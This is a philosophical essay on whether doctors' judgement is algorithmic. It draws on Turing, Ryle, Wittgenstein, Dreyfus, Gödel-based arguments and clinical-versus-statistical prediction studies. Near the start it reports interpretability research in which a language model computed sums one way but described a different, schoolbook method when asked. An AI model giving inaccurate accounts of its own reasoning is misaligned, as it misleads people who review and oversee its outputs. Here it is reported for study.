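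In one task, the model added 36 and 59 using two routes at the same time. One route worked with approximate sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. People learn a different method at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add the tens.

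The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the calculation in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. This is only one example of stated reasoning differing from actual reasoning, but anyone who reviews a medical recommendation will have to consider the possibility.

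The model's answer and its explanation both match the schoolbook rule, but the model doesn't use that rule to get the answer. Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would naturally conclude that it did.

The researchers found the same last-digit feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. It is hard to imagine a programmer writing an instruction to date journal articles this way.

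The researchers also gave the model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked for the one other symptom worth checking, the model suggested visual disturbances. Its internal activity included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not named. Pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to activating these features. When the researchers suppressed them, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which is a symptom of gallbladder disease. The model had formed a connection between findings and conclusions during training, whereas the programmers of MYCIN, an early system that advised on antibiotics, had to write more than 200 rules to make similar connections.

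We can't infer from these cases how language models usually add or diagnose. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected successes for publication. The medical case was a textbook one, and the model was small even when they studied it. But the third thesis is that computers *cannot* do without an explicit procedure, and if that means a written rule for the task, a few well-tested exceptions are enough to refute it.

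### Are the weights themselves a procedure?

A defender of the thesis might reply that the weights are the written rule. They are stored in a file, and together with the program that uses them, they determine every step from the patient's findings to the output. Turing's clerk could carry out those steps with pencil and paper and no medical knowledge. A procedure can be explicit even if it is very long. Using each of EfficientNet-B7's 66 million weights just once, at one a second, would take the clerk more than two years of nonstop work.

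This reply is right about execution. If an explicit procedure is anything written down that a person could carry out, then every learned model contains one, and the thesis is true of every program that has ever run. But this makes the thesis much less interesting, because people usually want an explicit procedure so they can read and challenge it.

CURB-65, for example, gives a point for urea over 7 mmol/L. A kidney specialist might object that some of her patients always have raised urea, so the point would exaggerate the severity of their pneumonia. She can identify the line she disagrees with and propose another cut-off. She could make the same objection to the 0.51 in the logistic unit. But a network with millions of weights usually has no single number for the importance of urea. A reader could check every multiplication, find them all correct, and still not know whether the model treats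 kidney patients sensibly. The file contains an explicit procedure for calculating the output, but no stated rule for assessing pneumonia.

There is no sharp boundary between readable and unreadable models. The pneumonia score, with 20 variables, falls between the readable model with four weights and the unreadable one with 66 million, though it is much nearer to the first. Better research tools could also make large models more readable. An obstetrician could assess the link from pregnancy and high blood pressure to pre-eclampsia. But in another case, the model suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from their diagram whether it was comparing the possible diagnoses.

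A hospital might look for a simple checklist that agrees with the model's past outputs. The checklist would be explicit, but the model would only match it rather than follow it, and might depart from it on the next patient. Even a perfectly accurate description of the model's own rule would not show that computers need an explicit procedure. If researchers write down the rule after the model has been in use for a year, the model has already worked for a year without anyone having written it.

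The third thesis is therefore true of the instructions a computer executes but not of the task it performs. A digital computer needs explicit instructions to do anything, but nobody needs to have written, or even to know, the rule by which a learned model classifies patients. The senior doctor likewise admits patients by a rule that nobody has written down, if she uses a rule at all. But we know that the computer carries out definite steps, because engineers built it to do so, and we don't know whether the same is true of the doctor.

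## What are the arguments that human judgement is not algorithmic?

Philosophers have offered four main arguments that the senior doctor's judgement, or anyone else's, isn't algorithmic. They are based on the open-endedness of ordinary life, the way people apply rules, the skills people can't put into words, and a theorem of mathematical logic. The first three give good reasons to think the doctor isn't consulting a procedure, but their supporters usually want a stronger conclusion. Only the argument from logic would rule out every algorithm, and it depends on an assumption that nobody has been able to justify.

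### Life without a rulebook

Drivers stop at a red light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both lights shine at once, the rule doesn't tell them what to do, and a driver who decides that it is safest to stop may run into some further difficulty later. Turing gave this example in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights, and then set out the argument that he thought people based on this fact:

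1. If people ran their lives by a fixed set of rules of conduct, they would be mere machines.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people cannot be machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The argument has the same form as "If she had pneumonia, she would be breathless; she doesn't have pneumonia; so she isn't breathless", which fails because she might be breathless from asthma. Similarly, a person without a rulebook might be a machine of some other kind.

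Turing suspected that people miss the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that people can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and his example was "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument becomes valid if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, because such laws govern every machine, so anything not governed by them can't be a machine. But the second premise is then that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, and nobody knows that to be true. We can look for such laws only by scientific observation, and Turing pointed out that we could never say we had searched enough.

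Turing supported this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. When someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. A person who entered a new number every two seconds for a thousand years would get through about 16 billion of the 10 million billion possibilities. The program followed fixed rules, but an observer would not have found them from its replies. So the senior doctor's decisions may follow a rule even if her colleagues study them for years without finding it.

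Medicine has plenty of cases like the faulty traffic light. Thornton's *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping* (2010) describes research on anaesthetists in which two formal guidelines conflicted over a patient and the clinician had to judge which one to follow. Luchins's *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012) borrows an example from the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, in which an algorithm gives a horse a very high chance of winning today's race, but a regular at the track knows that the horse broke its leg this morning. A programmer could add a rule about broken legs but could not add one in advance for every such surprise.

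The broken-leg example is a good reason not to leave hospital decisions to a checklist. But it is little evidence of how the racegoer reasoned, since he may have followed definite steps from "broken leg" to "won't win".

Turing's reply is limited, because something can obey laws of behaviour without running an algorithm, as Watt's governor does. Turing said that the nervous system is certainly not a machine that works in discrete steps, since a small error in the estimated size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. But he argued that a digital computer could still imitate a continuous machine well enough to fool a questioner. If asked for the value of π, for example, an analogue device might give a slightly inaccurate answer, and a computer could imitate this by choosing at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities.

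That reply concerns outputs. If the doctor's brain works like the governor, a program might match her decisions even though her brain runs no program. Whether an algorithm could reproduce her judgement is therefore a separate question from whether her judgement consists of an algorithm's steps. The argument from informality settles neither question, but it does establish that nobody could write a complete explicit procedure for human conduct.

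### Rules for applying rules

Suppose a hospital gave a junior doctor a rule for every difficulty its staff could think of. She would still have to see which rule applied. Medical students learn not to think of zebras when they hear hoofbeats, meaning that they should expect a common disease before a rare one. But *Don't think zebras*, an article on clinical education, points out that every such maxim has an opposite. A student who knows both still needs to know which to follow with a particular patient.

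Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, turned this sort of difficulty into a general argument. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule and then carry it out. His main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires the person to consider a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
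3. So to consider the rule intelligently, she would first have to consider another rule, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, yet people do act intelligently.
5. So some intelligent acts don't require anyone to consider a rule.

Ryle compared the doctrine to a world in which everyone borrows money but nobody has any to lend. He also imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all perfectly but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice when a maxim is relevant or can't see how to apply it. Teaching him more maxims about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he could recite those too without knowing when or how to apply them.

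The same thing can happen in reasoning. Ryle describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that one follows from the other. His teacher adds a further statement, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The pupil accepts that too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The puzzle comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, and Ryle said he had met no successful attempt to solve it. His own explanation was that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, and no additional fact can supply that ability. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes a similar argument about instructions for using a screwdriver. They help only someone who already knows how to apply instructions, and if that skill also needed instructions, nobody could start.

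Ludwig Wittgenstein made related remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one, discussed in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014), somebody goes shopping with a slip marked "five red apples". Wittgenstein asks how the shopkeeper knows to look up the colour red, and replies that explanations come to an end somewhere. In another, a teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could offer an interpretation of "add two", but the pupil could misunderstand that as well. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the passage that concludes this discussion, takes Wittgenstein to be arguing against the idea that understanding always depends on interpretation, since at some point people simply do what they have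 learned to do.

These arguments also apply to medicine. In *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, Thornton (2006) used Wittgenstein to argue that medical research and its guidelines rest on good judgement that nobody has codified. In *Recognizing Tacit Knowledge in Medical Epistemology*, Henry (2006) thought the regress was happening in evidence-based medicine. Its advocates wrote explicit rules for evaluating research and applying it to patients. When critics found each set of rules insufficient, the advocates added secondary rules for interpreting the primary ones, or vague concepts for handling uncertain situations. Henry blames the mistaken belief that all real knowledge must be explicit. Another possible explanation is that the rules were incomplete and the advocates were improving them, but even improved rules would need someone who could apply them.

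The regress counts against the view that people consult rules at every stage of a judgement, but not against the view that an algorithm could describe their judgement, because the steps of an algorithm by definition need no judgement. Turing's clerk doesn't look up how to write the figure 1, and a computer's circuits carry out an instruction without first reading another instruction on how to do so. If the senior doctor's nerve cells go through definite steps, no cell has to consider anything, so the regress never begins.

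Ryle's account is compatible with this. He wrote that when someone knows how to do a thing, principles or rules "in some way" govern her performance, and that we can always, in principle, explain why she tends to succeed. He also observed that logicians wrote down the rules of inference by studying arguments that people were already making well. People reasoned before Aristotle, and sharp pupils who have never heard of formal logic still do. On this account, someone might one day write down how the senior doctor decides, but she doesn't need that written account to make her decisions.

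But Ryle refused to say that such people know the rules "implicitly", which he dismissed as an evasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* agrees, arguing that a hidden mechanism that applies the rules would leave unexplained how it applies them correctly. And if the process is purely mechanical, we may wonder whether it is thinking at all, since thinking, unlike digestion, is something people do well or badly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, admitted that if mechanical answers to Ryle's questions are a mistake, "I am in trouble", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*.

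This objection is partly right, as a distinction of Turing's helps to show. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault stops it working as designed. It makes an error of conclusion when, for example, it types a false equation, which it can do while working perfectly. We can find errors of conclusion only if the output means something. So a complete list of the steps in a doctor's brain wouldn't tell us whether she was right to admit the patient. To judge that, we would need to know about pneumonia and the purpose of hospitals. This limits what the list could explain, but her brain might still be following those steps.

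Saul Kripke drew a much more radical conclusion from Wittgenstein in 1982. On his reading, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means by her words. Nothing about the pupil before he reached 1000 would settle whether he meant "add two" or "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Reiland reports, in an overview of the debate, that Kripke rejected answers based on both explicit instructions and dispositions. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right. If he was, his argument gives people no advantage over computers. A pocket calculator has given only finitely many answers, and its parts will eventually fail, so we could raise the same doubt about which sum it was doing.

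### What doctors know and can't say

If a doctor's rules run out at some point, she may then rely on another kind of knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a physician and chemist who turned to philosophy, called it tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles* gives the example of an experienced doctor who, standing beside a patient short of oxygen, senses much that she can't put into words. Her assessment would be very different if a junior doctor described the same patient to her over the telephone.

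Stephen Henry, Richard Zaner and Robert Dittus built an argument on Polanyi's idea in 2007. Raad (2008), in *Evaluating Sources of Clinical Knowledge*, a commentary for the American Medical Association's ethics journal, sets it out in roughly this way:

1. To understand a patient's story, a doctor uses several categories of information, such as words, tone of voice and facial expressions.
2. She can attend explicitly to only one category at a time, and handles the rest tacitly.
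3. Each category can become explicit on its own, but the connections between categories cannot. Anyone who studied them would have to use tacit knowledge to do so.
4. So nobody can make a medical decision fully explicit.

According to Raad, they added that the theory helps to distinguish people from computers, which don't take tacit information from experience into account.

Raad accepts that tacit knowledge exists and matters, but he doubts the third premise because its defenders never explain why the connections are beyond analysis. The connections may be unconscious, but they are still knowledge, and the brain may encode them in much the same way as explicit knowledge. Researchers could look for correlations between the words patients use and the decisions doctors make. If they found the connections, they could teach them to a computer, which can process several categories at once and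 so do explicitly what the doctor does tacitly.

This seems right, and the argument for the third premise is weak in any case. A researcher who uses tacit knowledge to study something can still produce an explicit result. Chemists rely on a practised eye and hand in the laboratory, and then publish a formula. Raad also concedes more than he needs to when he assumes that somebody must analyse the connections before a computer can use them. A model can learn them from records without that analysis. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another when researchers asked how it had done so. If a person did that, we would probably say her knowledge of how to add was tacit.

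The argument from tacit knowledge was stronger against older software. Goldman (1990), in *The tacit dimension of clinical judgment*, contrasted the dominant view that clinical judgement is fully explicit with the neglected view that tacit knowledge plays a substantial part in it, and inferred severe limits on expert systems. These programs, such as MYCIN, used rules drawn from the stated criteria of human experts, so they couldn't include knowledge that experts were unable to state. How severe this obstacle is depends on the task. Moor reports that in a preliminary evaluation experts found MYCIN's treatment recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, so experts must have been able to state much of what they knew.

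Luchins, a psychiatrist, supports the case for tacit knowledge with experiments on artificial grammars. Psychologists write rules for strings of letters, such as "p is always followed by c", and people learn to produce correct strings from experience. How well they do this has little to do with how well they can describe the rules. Early on, trying to work out the rules can make them worse at it, though it helps when the rules are few or obvious. After long practice they can state some of the rules, but unpractised people who use those stated rules do less well than the people who stated them. Luchins concludes that explicit rules can't fully transmit what the practised subjects know, and he thinks the same is true of clinical expertise.

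He is probably right about that, and the point is important for anyone who trains doctors. But the experiments don't easily support the claim that tacit knowledge isn't algorithmic, because the strings follow an algorithm that the psychologists wrote. The subjects learned to produce strings that fit the rules without being able to state the rules. Their own method may have been different from the psychologists' algorithm. Luchins says that psychologists think the subjects compare each new string with examples they remember, which a computer could also do.

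Luchins's discussion of chess has a similar problem. A chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 significant patterns, learned over about ten years, and can't fully explain how he sees the right move. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated millions of possible moves by explicit criteria. Luchins argues that explicit calculation works in chess because the board has 64 squares and the rules are fixed. In medicine, information about individuals is incomplete and nobody fully understands the rules, so he thinks implicit knowledge has the advantage. Yet he also reports that detailed computer models of pattern recognition account for many of the findings about chess masters, so the masters' implicit knowledge may itself be computable. And if knowledge acquired from many examples is an advantage in messy tasks, models trained on examples can have that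 advantage as well as doctors.

### Dreyfus and the red square

Hubert Dreyfus suspected that skilled activity involves no instructions of the kind a computer needs. He therefore thought the problem for computers went deeper than experts' inability to describe what they know. Thornton presents Dreyfus's argument through the task of picking a red square out of an array of coloured shapes. A programmer might write "Count the sides; if there are four, it is a square." The computer then needs instructions for identifying a side, perhaps by testing whether points lie on the shortest line between two ends, and further instructions for finding the points. If somebody objects that people do all of this unconsciously, Dreyfus asks how we know that they do, and why the instructions should stop at that level instead of an earlier or later one.

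Put generally, the argument goes like this:

1. To act skilfully, a person must pick out the features of a situation that matter.
2. If she did so by rules, she would need further rules to tell her when those applied, without end.
3. So at some point she responds directly to the situation, without a rule.
4. A computer that models intelligence has only rules to go on.
5. So no computer can reproduce skilled human behaviour.

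Dreyfus took his positive account from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this account, people find themselves in situations that already have practical significance for them, surrounded by things to use. A carpenter who is hammering well doesn't think about the hammer. He attends to it as an object with properties only when something goes wrong, such as when it is too heavy. Dreyfus called this immersed activity skilled coping, and he held that it involves no beliefs or rules, even tacit ones.

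Moor agreed with much of the description, including that people usually recognise a situation as a whole and pick out its essential features, even in an ambiguous context. His example was the pun "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had", whose several meanings readers grasp at once without being aware of any extensive analysis. But he replied that "what appears unlawlike, even capricious, at one level may be perfectly lawlike at another". Activities we are unaware of may underlie our intelligent behaviour, and computable functions may describe them. If so, a computer might one day carry them out.

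Moor claimed only that this was possible. Dreyfus's partial answer was that if people follow the lowest-level rules automatically, without instructions, we might as well say that skilled behaviour needn't involve unconscious instructions at any level. This is a fair response to someone who claims to know that the hidden rules exist, but it shows only that we need not assume them. Dreyfus needed to show that they are absent, or at least that no program could do the same job.

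Dreyfus also predicted, in a passage that Moor quotes, that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was extremely unlikely. Moor already had a modest counterexample in DENDRAL, a program that selected hypotheses about the structure of molecules. It was an expert on certain families of molecules, even compared with the best human performance, but in most of chemistry computers were at the level of a novice or worse. Moor took this as a reason to be suspicious of dogmatic claims on either side. Dreyfus's prediction has since clearly failed.

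Thornton also objects to Dreyfus's claim that skilled coping is mindless. In the research he describes, an anaesthetist watches the patient's head, glances at the monitors and adjusts the oxygen. She also draws on the patient's notes, a conversation before the operation and her knowledge of physiology. If her adjustments involve no concepts, it is hard to see how her medical knowledge could influence them. It would also be odd for concepts to appear only when something goes wrong. Thornton adds that calling the skill mindless will encourage people who already look down on it.

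He prefers the philosopher John McDowell's view that people can use concepts in action without first thinking in words. Someone who catches a frisbee is carrying out an idea, "catch this", and the catch can fit into her view of how to spend a summer's morning. A dog catching one has no such idea. Similarly, the senior doctor may use her concept of severe pneumonia when she admits a patient at a glance. She needn't have followed a rule, but she had reasons, and she may be able to give some of them afterwards.

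Thornton keeps Dreyfus's claim that general knowledge depends on responses to particular situations, and he thinks no general guideline can capture those responses. His claim is about guidelines that people could write and follow, but an algorithm doesn't have to be general in that way. It can use a huge number of details about a particular patient and be impossible to summarise usefully.

### What learning from examples changes

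Learned models undermine the fourth premise of Dreyfus's argument, at least in the sense he needed. A programmer who trains a network to find red squares writes no instructions about sides or points. The trained network executes multiplications and additions, which need no further rules for applying them. So the regress doesn't arise for the network, just as it may not arise for the brain.

Dreyfus was therefore more right than his failed prediction suggests. He argued well against trying to write intelligence down as rules, and learned models succeed partly because they don't depend on written rules. He was also right that a skill can exist before anyone can explain how it works. But he inferred that no computer can do a task if nobody can state the rules for it, and learned models show that this inference is invalid. A network that picks out red squares is an example of skill without written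 rules, but it doesn't show that people, including the anaesthetist, work in the same way.

The remaining argument is that people can perceive things that machines can't. In *Against the iDoctor*, Karches (2018) argues on this basis that computers shouldn't replace the judgement of primary care physicians. He claims that AI cannot adapt guidelines to an individual patient's needs. He uses Dreyfus to answer the objection that it might learn to, arguing that a physician has to attune her perception to the patient's history and physical examination, an ability that "seems uniquely human".

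Karches is right that a model has access only to what somebody has measured or recorded. If nobody enters that the patient looks grey, or that her husband died last week, the model can't respond to it. The experienced doctor on the telephone has much the same handicap, though, and nobody concludes that she can no longer judge. She lacks information, which is a practical limit and sometimes a serious one. This limit would support his conclusion about algorithms only if some of what she perceives at the bedside could never be an input to one, and his appeal to what "seems" uniquely human doesn't establish that. Karches also argues, following Heidegger, that an algorithmic approach distorts the relationship between physician and patient, which could be true even if the machine's judgement were excellent.

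Applying research to individual patients raises a similar difficulty. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* discusses court cases about suspected child abuse. Research can show how likely abuse generally is when a child has certain signs, but applying that to a particular child depends on what else the clinician knows about the family. The paper uses Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to describe what the clinician contributes. But some of what the clinician contributes is more evidence, which an algorithm could also use if someone supplied it.

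### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's work in logic proves that minds are not machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Unlike the other arguments, this one doesn't depend on whether anyone is aware of the algorithm or could write it down.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a machine could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931, Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. G is about whole numbers, but because Gödel encoded proofs as numbers, G amounts to "F does not prove G".

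Suppose F proved G. F is strong enough to verify the proof, so it would also prove that G has a proof. But this is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

Lucas and Penrose use this result against the view that an algorithm could capture human mathematical ability. A simplified version of their argument is:

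1. Suppose that some algorithm produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a mathematician can establish. Then a formal system F has those truths as its theorems.
2. F is consistent.
3. So F can't prove its sentence G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can establish a truth that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition.
6. So no algorithm captures what she can establish.

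The weak point is the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also establish that F is consistent. Similarly, a doctor with a test result showing raised urea must also know that the laboratory didn't mix up the samples before she knows that her patient's urea is raised. F can usually prove the conditional statement too, so proving it gives the mathematician no advantage over F.

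Gödel's second theorem makes the gap hard to close, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If F is consistent and captures everything the mathematician can establish, then she can't establish that F is consistent. She may feel sure that it is, but people have felt sure of inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. The mathematician may not even know which system F is, since an algorithm for everything she can prove might be too long and complicated for her to recognise as a description of herself.

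Penrose answered that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them and the argument concerns what they could establish by sound methods in principle. This makes the second premise more plausible but doesn't prove it. Our best methods could be consistent without our being able to establish this about a complete description of them. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that it can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but his theorems don't rule out the second.

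Turing dealt with an early version of the argument in 1950, using his own result about computers instead of Gödel's. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, we can describe a second machine and ask the first whether the second will ever answer "yes" to anything. If the description has a certain relation to the first machine, the first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing admitted that finding such a failure gives us a feeling of superiority. But we often answer questions wrongly ourselves, and we have beaten only one machine. Another machine might answer the question correctly, and nobody can beat every machine at once. Moor adds that these limits seem to apply to people as well. He thought computers would probably do better than people in a serious attempt to decide whether complicated programs would ever stop.

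If the argument were sound, it would prove more than any of the others, since it would rule out even an unconscious algorithm for human mathematics. But it would have little bearing on clinical judgement. The sentences it relies on concern what a formal system can prove, and a doctor deciding whether to admit a woman with pneumonia doesn't have to establish any of them. An algorithm might therefore match the doctor on every patient she will ever see, even if no algorithm could match a mathematician on every truth of arithmetic.

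## What do studies of clinicians show about how they decide?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have gathered a lot of evidence about clinicians' decisions, mostly by comparing clinicians with formulas. The results have damaged clinicians' reputation for good judgement, and related experiments cast doubt on whether people can explain their own choices. But these studies give only indirect evidence about whether a doctor's judgement is algorithmic, because a formula can match or beat her without working the way she does.

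### Copying a judge

Suppose the senior doctor rates a hundred pneumonia patients from 0 to 10 according to how urgently they need a bed. A statistician could then build a linear model of her ratings, which is a formula of this kind:

predicted rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a finding, such as the patient's age, and each b is the weight of that finding. The statistician squares the difference between the actual and predicted rating for each patient, then chooses a and the weights to make the sum of these squares as small as possible. With two findings, the formula might be −4 + 0.05 × age + 0.2 × breathing rate (the numbers are invented). For the 72-year-old woman, who is breathing 32 times a minute, this predicts a rating of 6. If the doctor gave her a 7, the prediction is 1 too low.

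The logistic unit described earlier learned from whether patients survived, whereas this formula learns only from the doctor's judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found that such formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, even though one would expect them to inherit the clinicians' mistakes and lose some of their insight.

Goldberg reanalysed a study in which the psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale. The task should have favoured the psychologists, because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered and that simply adding them up would miss it. Goldberg fitted a formula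 to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the formulas and the psychologists' own ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses.

The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The formulas averaged 0.31. Both figures are low and the difference is small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they were modelled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

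Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored or tired may rate a profile differently from the way he rated the same profile last week, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg set out the trade-off with an equation:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the psychologist's accuracy, meaning the correlation between his ratings and the diagnoses.
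- Rₛ measures how well his own formula predicts his ratings.
- Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the psychologist knows something useful that a weighted sum misses.

The accuracy of the formula that imitates the psychologist is G × Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which gives 0.31. The psychologist's own accuracy is this figure multiplied by his Rₛ of 0.77, which gives 0.24, plus the second term, which is about 0.05 when C is 0.08. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the observed 0.28 because Goldberg averaged each quantity separately.

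The psychologists seemed to know a little that their formulas missed, but departing from the formulas reduced their accuracy more than this knowledge raised it. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the inconsistency, and the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse than the average itself.

### What a good fit leaves open

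Goldberg thought it was probably a mistake to treat a formula that predicts a psychologist's ratings as a description of how he thinks. Even if the formula predicts the ratings with a correlation of 0.77, he may not be weighting the scores and adding them up, consciously or unconsciously. In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman had called such models "paramorphic". Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains that Hoffman meant that a weighted average could simulate the judges' thinking even though they were not computing one.

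A 1961 experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson shows how this can happen. They showed people ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness, and asked them to estimate the value of each. The experimenters had assigned the values with the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for the three features. Because this formula multiplies the features in pairs, the effect of size on an ellipse's value depends on its shape and greyness. Yet according to Dawes, an equally weighted sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

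In this case the experimenters wrote the rule, so we know that it wasn't a weighted sum. A statistician who had only the values might easily have concluded that it was. With a doctor, we have only her decisions, and nobody wrote the rule down beforehand.

The weights are also hard to determine. Dawes points out that if two findings x and y are unrelated, x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80. A doctor who gives breathing twice as much weight as urea will therefore often agree with a colleague who does the opposite. If both are slightly inconsistent, it may take many cases to tell them apart.

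A linear model of a doctor is therefore good evidence that her decisions fit a rule, at least roughly, but poor evidence that she decides by following it.

### Do formulas predict better?

Goldberg compared his formulas with the people they imitated. Most of the research instead uses formulas derived from patients' outcomes, as CURB-65 was. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this sort in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Some concerned psychiatric treatment, and others concerned outcomes such as success in training. In every study, the statistical method did as well as or better than human judgement.

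Later reviews covered more studies and reached a slightly milder conclusion. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average across studies of human health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, formal methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. A later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the clinicians' share at no more than 5% of 136 studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners and reports "somewhat greater accuracy for statistical methods".

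People often exaggerate these findings. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a commentary on the research, claims that there are no known cases in which clinicians reliably do better than formulas. That goes further than the figures from Grove and colleagues support, unless "reliably" is read very strictly. In many studies the two methods performed about equally well. But even equal performance is a problem for the view that years of experience give a doctor something no formula can match, since the formula is much cheaper.

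Dawes found that the formulas don't need good weights. He and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas for each of several tasks by choosing the weights at random, fixing only their signs so that every finding counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every finding the same weight. The table gives the correlations with the true outcomes for four of the tasks.

| Task | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
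|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the table, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, though only the first row is about clinicians and the judges' figure in the last row comes from just 23 students. The results suggest that the judges' strategies had little value beyond knowing which findings are good signs and which are bad. This undermines part of Goldberg's explanation, which was that the formula extracted the judge's strategy and removed the noise.

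Dawes thought experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. His best medical example was Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom had died. Expert doctors had examined the patients' biopsies, recorded various features of each one, and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

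In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) offers a theoretical justification for Meehl's result and emphasises that it is limited to problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Luchins objects that most of the studies took place in laboratories, where someone had already extracted a single decision with a few options from the continuing care of a patient. He thinks the clinician's harder problem is knowing when there is a decision to make and what the options are.

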